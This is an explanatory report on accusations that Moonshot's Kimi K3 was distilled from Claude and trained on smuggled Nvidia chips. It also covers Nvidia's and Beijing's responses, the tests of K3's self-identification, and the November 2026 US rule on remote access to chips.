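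Kimi K3's main training run almost certainly began before Fable came out. The run would have taken about 27 days on 20,000 H200s, and the reinforcement learning came after it. Both would hardly fit into the 37 days between Fable's release and K3's. Fable also could not have supplied a useful share of the tens of trillions of tokens for the main run.

Supervised fine-tuning, which follows the main run, needs far less text. If Moonshot collected 30,000 answers a day, the rate at which Anthropic says it forwarded customers' requests, it could have had 90,000 by June 12. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per answer, training K3 on them would take less than an hour on 256 B300s:

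90,000 answers × 10,000 tokens × 6 × 104 billion parameters ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations

5.6 × 10²⁰ ÷ 2.30 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 2,400 seconds ≈ 41 minutes

Moonshot would have needed a collection system ready on the day Fable came out. This is plausible because MiniMax had allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot could also have used Fable to write tasks or grade answers during reinforcement learning.

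Based on the dates, Moonshot could have used Fable in the last five weeks of K3's development, but that left little time for Fable to shape the model. Older Claude models fit the timetable much better, because Moonshot could have used the answers it allegedly collected before February at any stage of K3's training.

### Tests of K3 for traces of Claude

Soon after the release, users noticed that K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes a test on July 17 in which researchers asked K3 ten times which model it was, without giving it any other instructions. It answered Kimi six times and Claude four times. When they repeated the test on July 20, it answered Kimi every time, and they suspected that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers.

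The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found something similar, according to the same post. Most of the answers in which K3 claimed to be Claude came from one wording of the question. OpenAI and Alibaba models never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each. When Greenblatt wrote the opening words of some answers and let K3 continue them, it produced exact version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101".

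That name belongs to Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, so it isn't evidence that Moonshot used Fable. It isn't clear evidence of distillation from Opus 4.5 either, because Greenblatt found that real Claude models never give these version names when they talk about themselves. K3 therefore probably did not learn the name from Claude's ordinary answers. It could have learned it from public code, since programmers write such names into software that uses Claude.

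A model can also pick up another model's identity from training data that never names it. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* trained open models on answers that models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every example that named a model or a laboratory. The trained models often began to identify as GPT or Claude anyway. Moonshot could therefore have deleted the word "Claude" from its data and still have produced a model that called itself Claude.

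The same result makes the name poor evidence of large-scale copying, since 1,000 answers were enough and the internet now contains far more text than that from Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when someone asks it in Chinese what model it is.

K3's style provides some evidence against heavy copying. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, while K3 used them in 11%. K3 behaved as cautiously and honestly as Claude, but so did GPT-5.2. Telling K3 to act as Claude barely changed its style, and the researchers concluded that any Claude text in K3's training had blended into a single personality. They did not test Fable, and they described their results as "not proof" of distillation.

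In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of forwarding some requests to Claude. The July 17 test used Moonshot's online service, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. If Moonshot was already forwarding requests at that time, a few of the answers could have come from Claude. Tests on the published weights do not have this problem.

### How much distillation could explain

The best argument that distillation mattered is that K3 is strongest where copying helps most. Anthropic said Moonshot had concentrated on coding, tool use and vision, and K3 did especially well at front-end coding and work as an agent. Mowshowitz judged that K3's later training was closer to the American frontier than its main training run, which Greenblatt estimated was about eight months behind. Relying on copied answers would produce this pattern, but so would spending heavily on in-house reinforcement learning,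 as Moonshot did.

On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of systematic distillation. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies said distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also said the six had together obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

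Billions of tokens are a lot for fine-tuning but very little for a main training run. If Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 17 billion tokens, or about 0.06% of the 30 trillion that K3 plausibly trained on. That much text could noticeably improve a model's coding, but Moonshot would still have needed almost all of the computing for the main run.

Other experts thought K3 showed that Moonshot could develop strong models itself. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, told The Information that K3 was the first real challenge to the idea that Chinese laboratories were "just distilling American intelligence". Arena's users had preferred K3 to Fable for front-end coding, which would be surprising if K3 were only an imitation. But with further training, a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from on one task, so the ranking does not rule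 out distillation. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some emphasised K3's technical innovations.

Those innovations are public and older than Fable. Claude's answers would not have shown Moonshot how to design the attention method it had already tested in Kimi Linear, or how to keep 896 experts evenly loaded. K3's size also accounts for part of its improvement over earlier Kimi models.

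K3 also fits the pace of Chinese progress, so a sudden boost from Fable isn't needed to explain it. Mowshowitz cites a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities that put K3 exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Alibaba introduced a 2.4-trillion-parameter model three days after K3's launch and said that it trailed only Fable. The trend could still include years of distillation from older American models, since the US agencies also accused Alibaba and DeepSeek.

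Mowshowitz thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. That view fits the evidence better than either the agencies' claim or a complete denial.

### The replies from Beijing and Moonshot

Deutsche Welle reported that China's Commerce Ministry replied in the week after Kratsios's post. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a full translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and had no legal basis. It argued that US officials had ignored the very short time between the releases of the American and Chinese models, which is essentially Xia's argument.

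The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. At least one American AI company, Thinking Machines, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to develop its own model, according to Gordon. However, Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so American companies do not need false accounts to use it.

The ministry said there was no evidence for the charge, but it did not deny that Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers. Its statement was therefore more careful than the flat rejection CSET describes. It also did not mention Nvidia chips, Thailand or export controls. In September, the ministry also rejected the security agencies' claims as groundless, according to 林.

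As far as is known, Moonshot has not published a formal answer to Kratsios. Xia's joke was only about the time available for distillation. Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about Anthropic's September accusations.

### How the copying and chip accusations relate

Chips and copied answers are partly substitutes. A company with thousands of Blackwells can let its own model attempt a task 100 times, while a company short of chips gains more by buying a finished solution from Claude. If Moonshot had plenty of Blackwells for reinforcement learning, it had less need to copy, and vice versa.

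Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is true of reinforcement learning on tasks collected from Claude, which can use as much computing as any other reinforcement learning. It is much less true of fine-tuning on finished answers, which a few hundred chips can do in hours. A company might also want both distillation and advanced chips, to get the best possible model quickly.

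Proving one accusation would therefore do little to prove the other. Anthropic's account records could show that Moonshot collected answers from Fable, but not which chips it later used to train on them. A contract for GB300s in Thailand could show where Moonshot got computing power, but not whose text it used for training.

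## What Nvidia and its chief executive said

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, defended Chinese AI models in an interview the day before the White House made its accusation. Some coverage suggested that he had rejected the accusation, but he is not known to have denied that Moonshot used banned chips. Huang and Nvidia have considerably changed what they say about chip smuggling in general since 2025.

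### What Huang disagreed with

Huang discussed Kimi K3 with Axios on Tuesday, July 21, the day before Michael Kratsios published his post. Fortune's article on the interview, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), came out on Wednesday afternoon, so readers could easily mistake Huang's remarks for a reply to Kratsios. The summary of *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026), an article published on Thursday, July 23, adds "Nvidia's boss disagrees" after the accusations about chips and distillation.

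Huang argued against a ban on Chinese open models, saying American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*. The White House was reportedly considering conditions on the models' use, such as making American companies accept liability for security breaches. Huang rejected the idea that a downloaded model gives Beijing a hidden way in, saying the company that runs it can modify it and limit what it can access.

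He also said investors had "misunderstood the impact of Kimi", as they had DeepSeek's in 2025. In his view, cheap models bring AI to more people, which increases demand for chips and data centres. Lee (2026), in *'Don't panic about Kimi K3'*, reported that Huang addressed fears of overinvestment the same day.

The interview came closest to the accusations against Moonshot when Huang discussed distillation. Hours earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the government was examining Chinese models for stolen American technology and might impose sanctions. Huang replied that learning from other AI was "fundamental to intelligence", but that companies should face consequences for violating contracts or privacy. His reply left open whether Moonshot had copied Claude. Axios' account of the interview contains nothing about Moonshot's chips.

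Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's post, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). A week after the post, Huang again defended open-weight models and opposed the ban on Chinese ones that some officials wanted, as Hess (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns US officials about banning Chinese open-weight models*. No published report appears to quote him on which chips Moonshot used.

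Huang came closest to addressing the reports on December 1, 2026, when two House committees questioned him under oath. Asked whether Nvidia supported Chinese laboratories that were training models on Blackwells, he said he had "no direct knowledge", according to IANS's *Republican House chairmen release Nvidia chief Huang's interview transcript* (2026). He added that Chinese companies had access to American cloud providers in Southeast Asia, and that those clouds contained Blackwells.

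That answer makes Kratsios's claim about Thailand more plausible in general but does not confirm it. *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) highlights 13 points, none of which mentions Moonshot. Two days later, Huang said at a Senate hearing that Nvidia would look into reports of Blackwells in China but could not yet draw any conclusions, according to a newsletter's partial transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

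### How Nvidia's account of smuggling changed

In May 2025, Huang told Bloomberg there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025) reports that he gave two reasons. He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack, and that Nvidia's customers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying.

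The point about weight is reasonable for 72-chip racks, including the GB300s that Kratsios later described. It does not apply to individual chips or smaller servers, as Serrano (2026) pointed out in *Jensen Huang's Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him*. Chinese distributors were openly selling B200s around that time. The point about customers is reasonable for a large cloud company that expects to buy chips for many years, but less convincing for a little-known company that can make a fortune from a few large orders.

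Nvidia soon found reason for doubt in its own dealings. In June 2025, a month after the interview, it decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that rented chips to Alibaba. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine "some of the boxes" during inspections (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Yet Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million of chips after putting it on an internal block list, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026).

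In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had obtained Blackwells from data centres that smugglers had set up abroad and then taken apart. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom data centers" and had received no tips about them. It called that kind of smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursued every tip, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia: Reports of an Elaborate Chinese GPU Smuggling Operation Are ‘Far-fetched’* (2025). Nvidia was addressing only this method of smuggling and did not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwells, which it could have got another way. Three months later, prosecutors in the Super Micro case described the use of dummy servers, which made such elaborate deception seem much more plausible.

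On June 24, 2026, at a session after Nvidia's annual stockholder meeting, Huang said that trying to build a data centre from smuggled chips was a dead end because Nvidia would not support or repair them.

On November 10, Bloomberg described the documents about B300 servers in Qingyang. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers and did not receive its support, according to Stan. Super Micro, which made the servers, said it did no business with them and followed all US export rules. Both statements could be true even if the servers were where the documents placed them, because Nvidia supplies chips to server manufacturers, and a server can pass through several dealers before it reaches a company like Lingmeixin. In the statements Stan reports, neither Nvidia nor Super Micro disputes that the servers were in China.

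Congress questioned Jensen Huang in December after news reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Nobody has charged her, and he says he never gave her confidential information.

Accounts of the House interview differ on how much Huang conceded about smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) says he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. He would not say whether he stood by his 2025 statement. But Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang now agreed that some chips had reached China. IANS quotes Huang from the transcript as saying, "I see reports of it. And I'm not denying it," which fits the committee's version better.

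At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China.

Huang still defended Nvidia's conduct. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or would do so. That claim would be true even if many customers had diverted chips, as long as Nvidia had not believed they were doing so. He also wrote that smuggling was too complex for any one company to stop.

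### The dispute over Megaspeed and Alibaba

Huang has also denied the allegations about Megaspeed. He has said that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, and at the Senate hearing he said site visits had turned up no evidence for the allegations. Nvidia had compared the equipment in Megaspeed's data centres with its own shipping records.

Such a count is useful only if it covers the right companies. The New York Times used corporate filings to trace nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies in China with ties to Alice Huang and her family, according to Serrano. Twenty-eight of the servers had Blackwells, and most of the others had H100s or H200s. The newspaper could not establish exactly when the servers entered China. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press and did not yet know all of them.

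The Information, citing people familiar with a related Chinese company, also reported that Megaspeed either rented its chips to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia or shipped them into China. It wrote that Alice Huang had told colleagues and customers she could always get chips because of her relationships at Nvidia. Jensen Huang told the Senate that this was "her boasting" and untrue, and that Nvidia's business team had managed the account.

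Press reports say Alibaba, a tenant of Megaspeed, also lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as security, which led Grunewald to say it looked almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. If it did, selling them to Alibaba without a US licence would have violated the headquarters test, even if they never left Malaysia. But the loan alone would not prove ownership, since lenders routinely take a borrower's assets as security. Alibaba also supplied computing power to Moonshot, but no published report traces any of Megaspeed's chips to Moonshot.

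### Whether smuggled chips are a dead end

Huang argued in June that an AI data centre needs "trusted hardware, software, networking, and continuing support" (The Next Web, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026). A company that bought smuggled servers would have trouble getting them to work and could not call Nvidia when something broke. If he is right, the Blackwell servers that Moonshot reportedly used inside China could not have contributed much to K3.

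Software is the weakest part of the argument. Nvidia lets anyone download its drivers and basic programming tools, and the most widely used training software is open source. Updates to firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, often come from the server manufacturer, which might refuse to provide them, but a server can run for a long time on its original version. Moonshot's engineers also write their own software for moving data between Nvidia chips, so they need less help than most customers.

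Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence, which helps identify where its chips are. This could make updates riskier for owners of smuggled chips, who would have to avoid any software that reported the chips' location.

Repairs are a more serious problem because chips fail often in large training runs. In 2024, Meta reported on 54 days of training for its largest Llama 3 model, using 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips and faults in their memory interrupted the work about 220 times. At the same rate, 2,700 B300s, about the number Moonshot would have needed to finish K3's main run in 90 days, would have had about 60 such faults:

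220 ÷ (16,384 chips × 54 days) × 2,700 chips × 90 days ≈ 60 faults

Some faults clear up when technicians restart the machine. Even if all 60 chips had to be replaced, eight spare servers would hold enough of them, adding only a little over 2% to a cluster of about 335 servers. The true cost would be higher, since smuggled servers may have been damaged on the way, new Blackwells may fail more often than H100s, and a skilled technician would have to move chips between servers. But a company with the money for such a cluster could probably buy the spares too.

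China also has independent repair shops. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies there were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, and that one handled up to 500 a month. The chips were mainly H100s and A100s, so the report is better evidence that Hopper and older chips can be repaired in China than that Blackwell chips can.

Prices are further evidence that smuggled servers work. In June a B300 server in China cost nearly double the US list price, according to The Next Web, and sellers in Shenzhen were asking far more by November. Buyers are unlikely to pay that much for machines they expect to fail within months, even when servers are scarce. The prices are weaker evidence that big clusters work, because a buyer who only wants to run finished models can manage with a few servers.

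Huang's argument is stronger for GB300 racks, where a fault can affect a system of 72 chips. The machines in The Information's report were eight-chip servers, which are much easier to maintain without Nvidia.

The argument does not apply to chips in Thailand. A Thai cloud company that had bought its GB300s legally could get normal support, which would also benefit a customer in Beijing. A lack of support makes smuggled chips more expensive and less reliable, but not useless. It also gives Chinese laboratories another reason to rent chips abroad.

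### Huang's case for selling to China

Huang has opposed broad limits on chip sales for years. According to Decoding Fox News, he said on a May 2025 earnings call that shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition strengthened them abroad and weakened America's position, and Senator Ruben Gallego reminded him of the remark at the December hearing.

The argument is that Chinese AI companies that cannot buy chips from Nvidia will buy them from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which can spend the money on better designs. Developers would then write their software for those chips and depend less on Nvidia's. Eventually the Chinese suppliers could offer other countries a complete alternative. Huang's written testimony to the Senate starts from the same idea, that the US is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology.

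Beijing's behaviour offers some support for this. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and delayed the H200 partly to create demand for domestic chips, so they apparently also believed that Nvidia's sales held Huawei back. But the same facts weaken his conclusion. If Beijing limits imports whenever they threaten Huawei, Washington cannot keep China dependent on Nvidia just by allowing more sales. Those sales would mostly supply chips that Chinese companies could not yet replace, which are the ones they most need for frontier models.

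Huang told the Senate that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". However, he does not seem to think the ban on selling Blackwells to China is good policy. In his House interview he said that selling them there would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and he called Blackwell "a last-generation product now".

This fits another principle in his testimony, that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. By that principle, Nvidia could sell a chip to China once it had a better one to sell at home. Supporters of controls can object that a chip's age matters less than how many a laboratory can get. Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Hoppers, which are even older.

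At the hearing, senators from both parties argued for tighter controls. The chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called this unacceptable. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met any American who wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the US (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

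Huang defended Nvidia's view that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. This answers only part of Warren's concern, because an army that did not depend on American chips for its own equipment might still benefit from a model that a private company had trained on them. Huang had also said in his House interview that he was unfamiliar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology and would defer to the government on them.

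Huang worries most about a strong Chinese chip industry some years from now, while supporters of controls worry about what Chinese laboratories can do with American chips today. Kimi K3 does not settle the argument. If Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips, one of China's best laboratories still depended on American technology, as Huang would want, but it also used that technology to come within a few points of the leading American models, as his critics fear.

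### Nvidia's commercial interest

In its 2026 financial year, Nvidia earned about 9% of its $216 billion revenue from China, including Hong Kong, or about $19 billion. The year before, it earned 13% of about $130 billion there, or about $17 billion. China's share fell mainly because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

Huang's defence of Kimi K3 also served Nvidia's interests, as he openly acknowledged. "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers," he said, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. Anyone can download K3, but running it takes a lot of chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among Nvidia's customers, had accused Chinese companies of copying their models, so some important buyers disliked Huang's position.

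His interest in the smuggling question is harder to judge. The first buyer pays Nvidia wherever a chip ends up, so a large smuggling trade can add to its sales. Grunewald notes that in most known cases, an obscure company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear use for. But Senator Chris Van Hollen pointed out that American companies wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply at the time. If Nvidia could have sold Megaspeed's chips to them instead, it gained little from the orders and took on considerable legal and political risk.

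## What the US government did next, and how it changed Moonshot's access to chips

The US government is not known to have punished Moonshot. But in November 2026 it restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad, and within days Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia.

### The investigation and the threatened penalties

In the week of Kratsios's post, BIS confirmed a formal investigation into whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were accessing advanced American chips. The same week, an administration official told The Information that there had been preliminary talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts US exports to named foreign organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also warned that week that Chinese companies might face sanctions if their models contained stolen American technology.

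| Step | Who decides | Known status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of Chinese firms' access to chips | BIS | No published findings |
| Adding Moonshot to the Entity List | A committee of government departments | No announced decision |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Treasury Department | None announced |
| Restricting remote access to chips | BIS, directed by the Treasury and the National Security Council | In force since November 19 |

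Such investigations are slow, so the lack of findings means little. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). They didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 2026.

The Megaspeed case also shows that the government can list a company without proving that it diverted chips. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, one of them an Alibaba subsidiary, because of a "significant risk" that they would divert chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any of them had done so. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, which the Treasury joins in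 some cases, made the decision. The committee can add a company by majority vote.

The Information reported that Commerce could list Moonshot if BIS concluded that the company had used US chips to train its models improperly on an American laboratory's models. Such a finding would combine the accusations about chips and copying. Under the committee's usual standard, however, specific facts pointing to a serious risk could be enough to list the company, even if BIS never established how Moonshot trained K3.

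### What a listing would stop

Each company in the Megaspeed group now needs a licence for every item covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume it should refuse. If Moonshot's entry had the same terms, the effect would depend on what Moonshot was trying to obtain.

A listing would do little to change Moonshot's access to Blackwells, which it already has almost no chance of buying legally. It would matter more for H20s and H200s, for which BIS has been willing to consider licences, and for ordinary American software, network equipment and laptops. It would not directly stop Alibaba from renting its existing chips in China to Moonshot.

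The Entity List does not stop anyone from buying a listed company's shares or lending it money, though it may make investors and lenders more cautious. Separate Treasury rules, in force since January 2025, bar Americans from many kinds of investment in Chinese companies that develop AI models using more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute. K3's main training run probably took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so those rules may already block many American investments in Moonshot.

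Companies anywhere in the world would need a licence to send Moonshot goods subject to US rules, though they could still buy its services. But if the Treasury put Moonshot on its main sanctions list, Americans could no longer do business with the company, and many foreign banks would refuse its payments to avoid trouble with Washington.

An Entity List entry restricts what companies can send to Moonshot but doesn't cover what they have already received from it, including Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that developers around the world have been free to use, copy, modify and distribute the model since July 27. A company that runs K3 on its own servers doesn't need Moonshot's help to continue. Sanctions could make American companies unsure whether they may legally keep using the model, but could not remove the existing copies.

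Another Chinese lab's experience suggests that being put on the Entity List would hinder Moonshot but not stop it. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025. It has since gone public in Hong Kong and released GLM-5.2, which ranked second to K3 among open-weight models in July 2026.

### How the November rule came about

By August 7, within weeks of K3's release, a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that the administration might show companies a draft rule as early as September.

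The remote access rule took longer than that. On November 12, when the Commerce Department was under criticism and the Megaspeed affair was in the news, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it. BIS released the text a few days later, and the rule took effect on November 19.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Although Bessent's department is not known to have sanctioned Moonshot, it helped write the measure that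 has affected the company most.

("Super intelligence" in the title just means AI. An executive order requires agencies to use the new term.)

### Who now needs a licence

Before November 19, BIS treated computing power supplied through the cloud as outside its rules. It has not fully abandoned that position. The new rule still applies to the movement of chips, but it makes the need for a licence depend on who will use them remotely. There are four main cases:

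- **New chips for a data centre that serves Chinese companies.** Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies to data centres anywhere abroad, so it covers Europe as well as Southeast Asia.
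- **Chips that are already abroad.** If a data centre later begins to provide that much computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence.
- **Data centres that already had such customers.** They have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", as BIS puts it.
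- **Chips for five countries.** Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

BIS will consider applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, which is more favourable than the presumption of denial for selling them Blackwells. But a data centre that named Moonshot as its customer would be unlikely to get an easy review after the White House's accusation.

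### How much computing power is "significant"

The limit is 12,000,000 points of total processing performance (TPP), the score that BIS uses for individual chips, added up over all the chips involved. A GB300 does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its score is about 60,000:

12,000,000 ÷ (15,000 × 4) = 200 chips

That is slightly less than three racks. The table gives the equivalent number of other chips, based on Nvidia's specifications, and how long that many would take to repeat K3's main training run, again assuming 30 trillion tokens and 40% of top speed.

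| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips within the limit | Time to repeat K3's main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 3 years |
| B300 | 54,000 | about 220 | 3 years |
| H200 | 15,800 | about 760 | 2 years |

Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments, fine-tuning or a small reinforcement learning run, but not enough to train a frontier model in a useful time. It can also serve some customers, since 220 B300s would make three of the 64-chip groups that Moonshot recommends for running K3.

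A company might try to get round the limit by renting 200 chips in each of 20 data centres. The rule partly addresses this because, according to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies across "linked" data centres, meaning facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The 20 sites might well count as linked if they constantly exchanged gradients to train one model, but they might not if each handled different users' questions, especially if they had different owners.

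The rule covers both training and inference, but inference is much easier to divide into small, independent pieces. This may explain SemiAnalysis's prediction that Chinese laboratories will train models in China and run them abroad.

### How providers must check their customers

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must now investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. For example, a Thai data centre that rents servers to a company registered in Singapore has to find out whether that company has a Chinese parent.

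The rule also covers indirect access to computing power. If the Singapore company is a cloud provider that resells the capacity, the data centre's operator needs to know whether the eventual users are Chinese. The operator now has a strong reason to ask, but it still relies on the reseller's answer.

A request for 5,000 GB300s from a new company with no obvious business would be a warning sign, as would engineers logging in mainly from Beijing. A provider that ignored such signs could be treated as having known.

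BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they receive. This could matter in Thailand and Malaysia, where local authorities are better placed than American officials to inspect data centres.

### What the rule leaves open

It is unclear whether several Chinese customers at one data centre share a single limit. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China and in another to computing power for "companies". If the limit is shared, a data centre with ten small Chinese customers could need a licence even though none of them could train a large model. If each customer has its own limit, Chinese companies could use far more chips in total.

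The exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, could be hard to enforce. BIS does not consider these systems a comparable threat to national security. Moonshot's chatbot would not qualify, but the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model, so a provider would have to monitor what its customer used them for as well as check who the customer was.

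The rule appears not to cover chips in the United States, because it applies only to exports and to transfers abroad. BIS would need some other authority to stop a Chinese company from renting a server in a Texas data centre. However, American cloud companies may not want Moonshot as a customer, and the government can supervise them more easily than foreign ones.

The penalty for existing arrangements is also vague. An operator that misses the February deadline risks losing access to new chips. That would seriously threaten a growing cloud company, but it would matter much less to one that was set up to serve a single Chinese customer and did not plan to expand.

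The measure is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS can revise it after hearing from the public. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster says companies should comment in particular on the limit and the treatment of linked data centres.

Besides the Remote Access Security Act, another bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in 2025. Location checks could reveal that servers sold to a Thai company had moved to China, but not that a Chinese company was using them in Thailand.

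### Moonshot's search for chips for Kimi K4

Moonshot needed more computing power just as the US government was restricting access to it. In July the company was reportedly already looking for more Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a larger model it was planning. Moonshot is not known to have published K4's size or release date.

The jump from K2 to K3 gives some idea of what the company might need. K3's main run took about six times as many operations as K2's. If K4's took six times as many as K3's, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The 20,000 chips that Alibaba reportedly supplied, if they were H200s, would take more than five months:

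1.12 × 10²⁶ ÷ 7.92 × 10¹⁸ operations per second ≈ 14.2 million seconds ≈ 164 days

The European clusters of 8,000 or more chips that Moonshot was discussing in early November would have made a large difference. The company was looking for Blackwells, according to Tom's Hardware. At 40% of their top speed, 8,000 B300s could do almost as much work as the whole Alibaba cluster. Together, the two clusters could finish the run in about 86 days if they divided the work perfectly. Moonshot mainly wanted the European chips for inference, but using them for that could have freed other chips for training.

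The new rule took effect two weeks later. A cluster of 8,000 B300s has a combined TPP of about 432 million, 36 times the limit, so the European data centre would now need a licence to supply it. No report says whether the talks have continued.

The Information reported, citing two people, that Moonshot scrapped the Indonesian deal the week the government announced the rule. Indonesia is one of the five countries that now need a licence for new shipments. Even if the chips had already arrived, the 90-day period would have helped only if the data centre had been supplying Moonshot before the rule came out.

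This is the clearest known effect of US policy on Moonshot's computing supply. The timing and the reported reason both suggest that the rule caused it, and the deal was large enough to matter. However, the account comes from two anonymous people, and Moonshot may look for the same capacity elsewhere.

The effect on chips that Moonshot was already using could be larger, but it depends on where they are. Twenty thousand H200s have a combined TPP of about 316 million. The rule on foreign data centres does not affect Alibaba's cluster if it is in China, but if it is in Malaysia, for example, its operator must get a licence by February or risk losing future supplies. The same deadline applies if Moonshot is still using more than 200 GB300s in Thailand.

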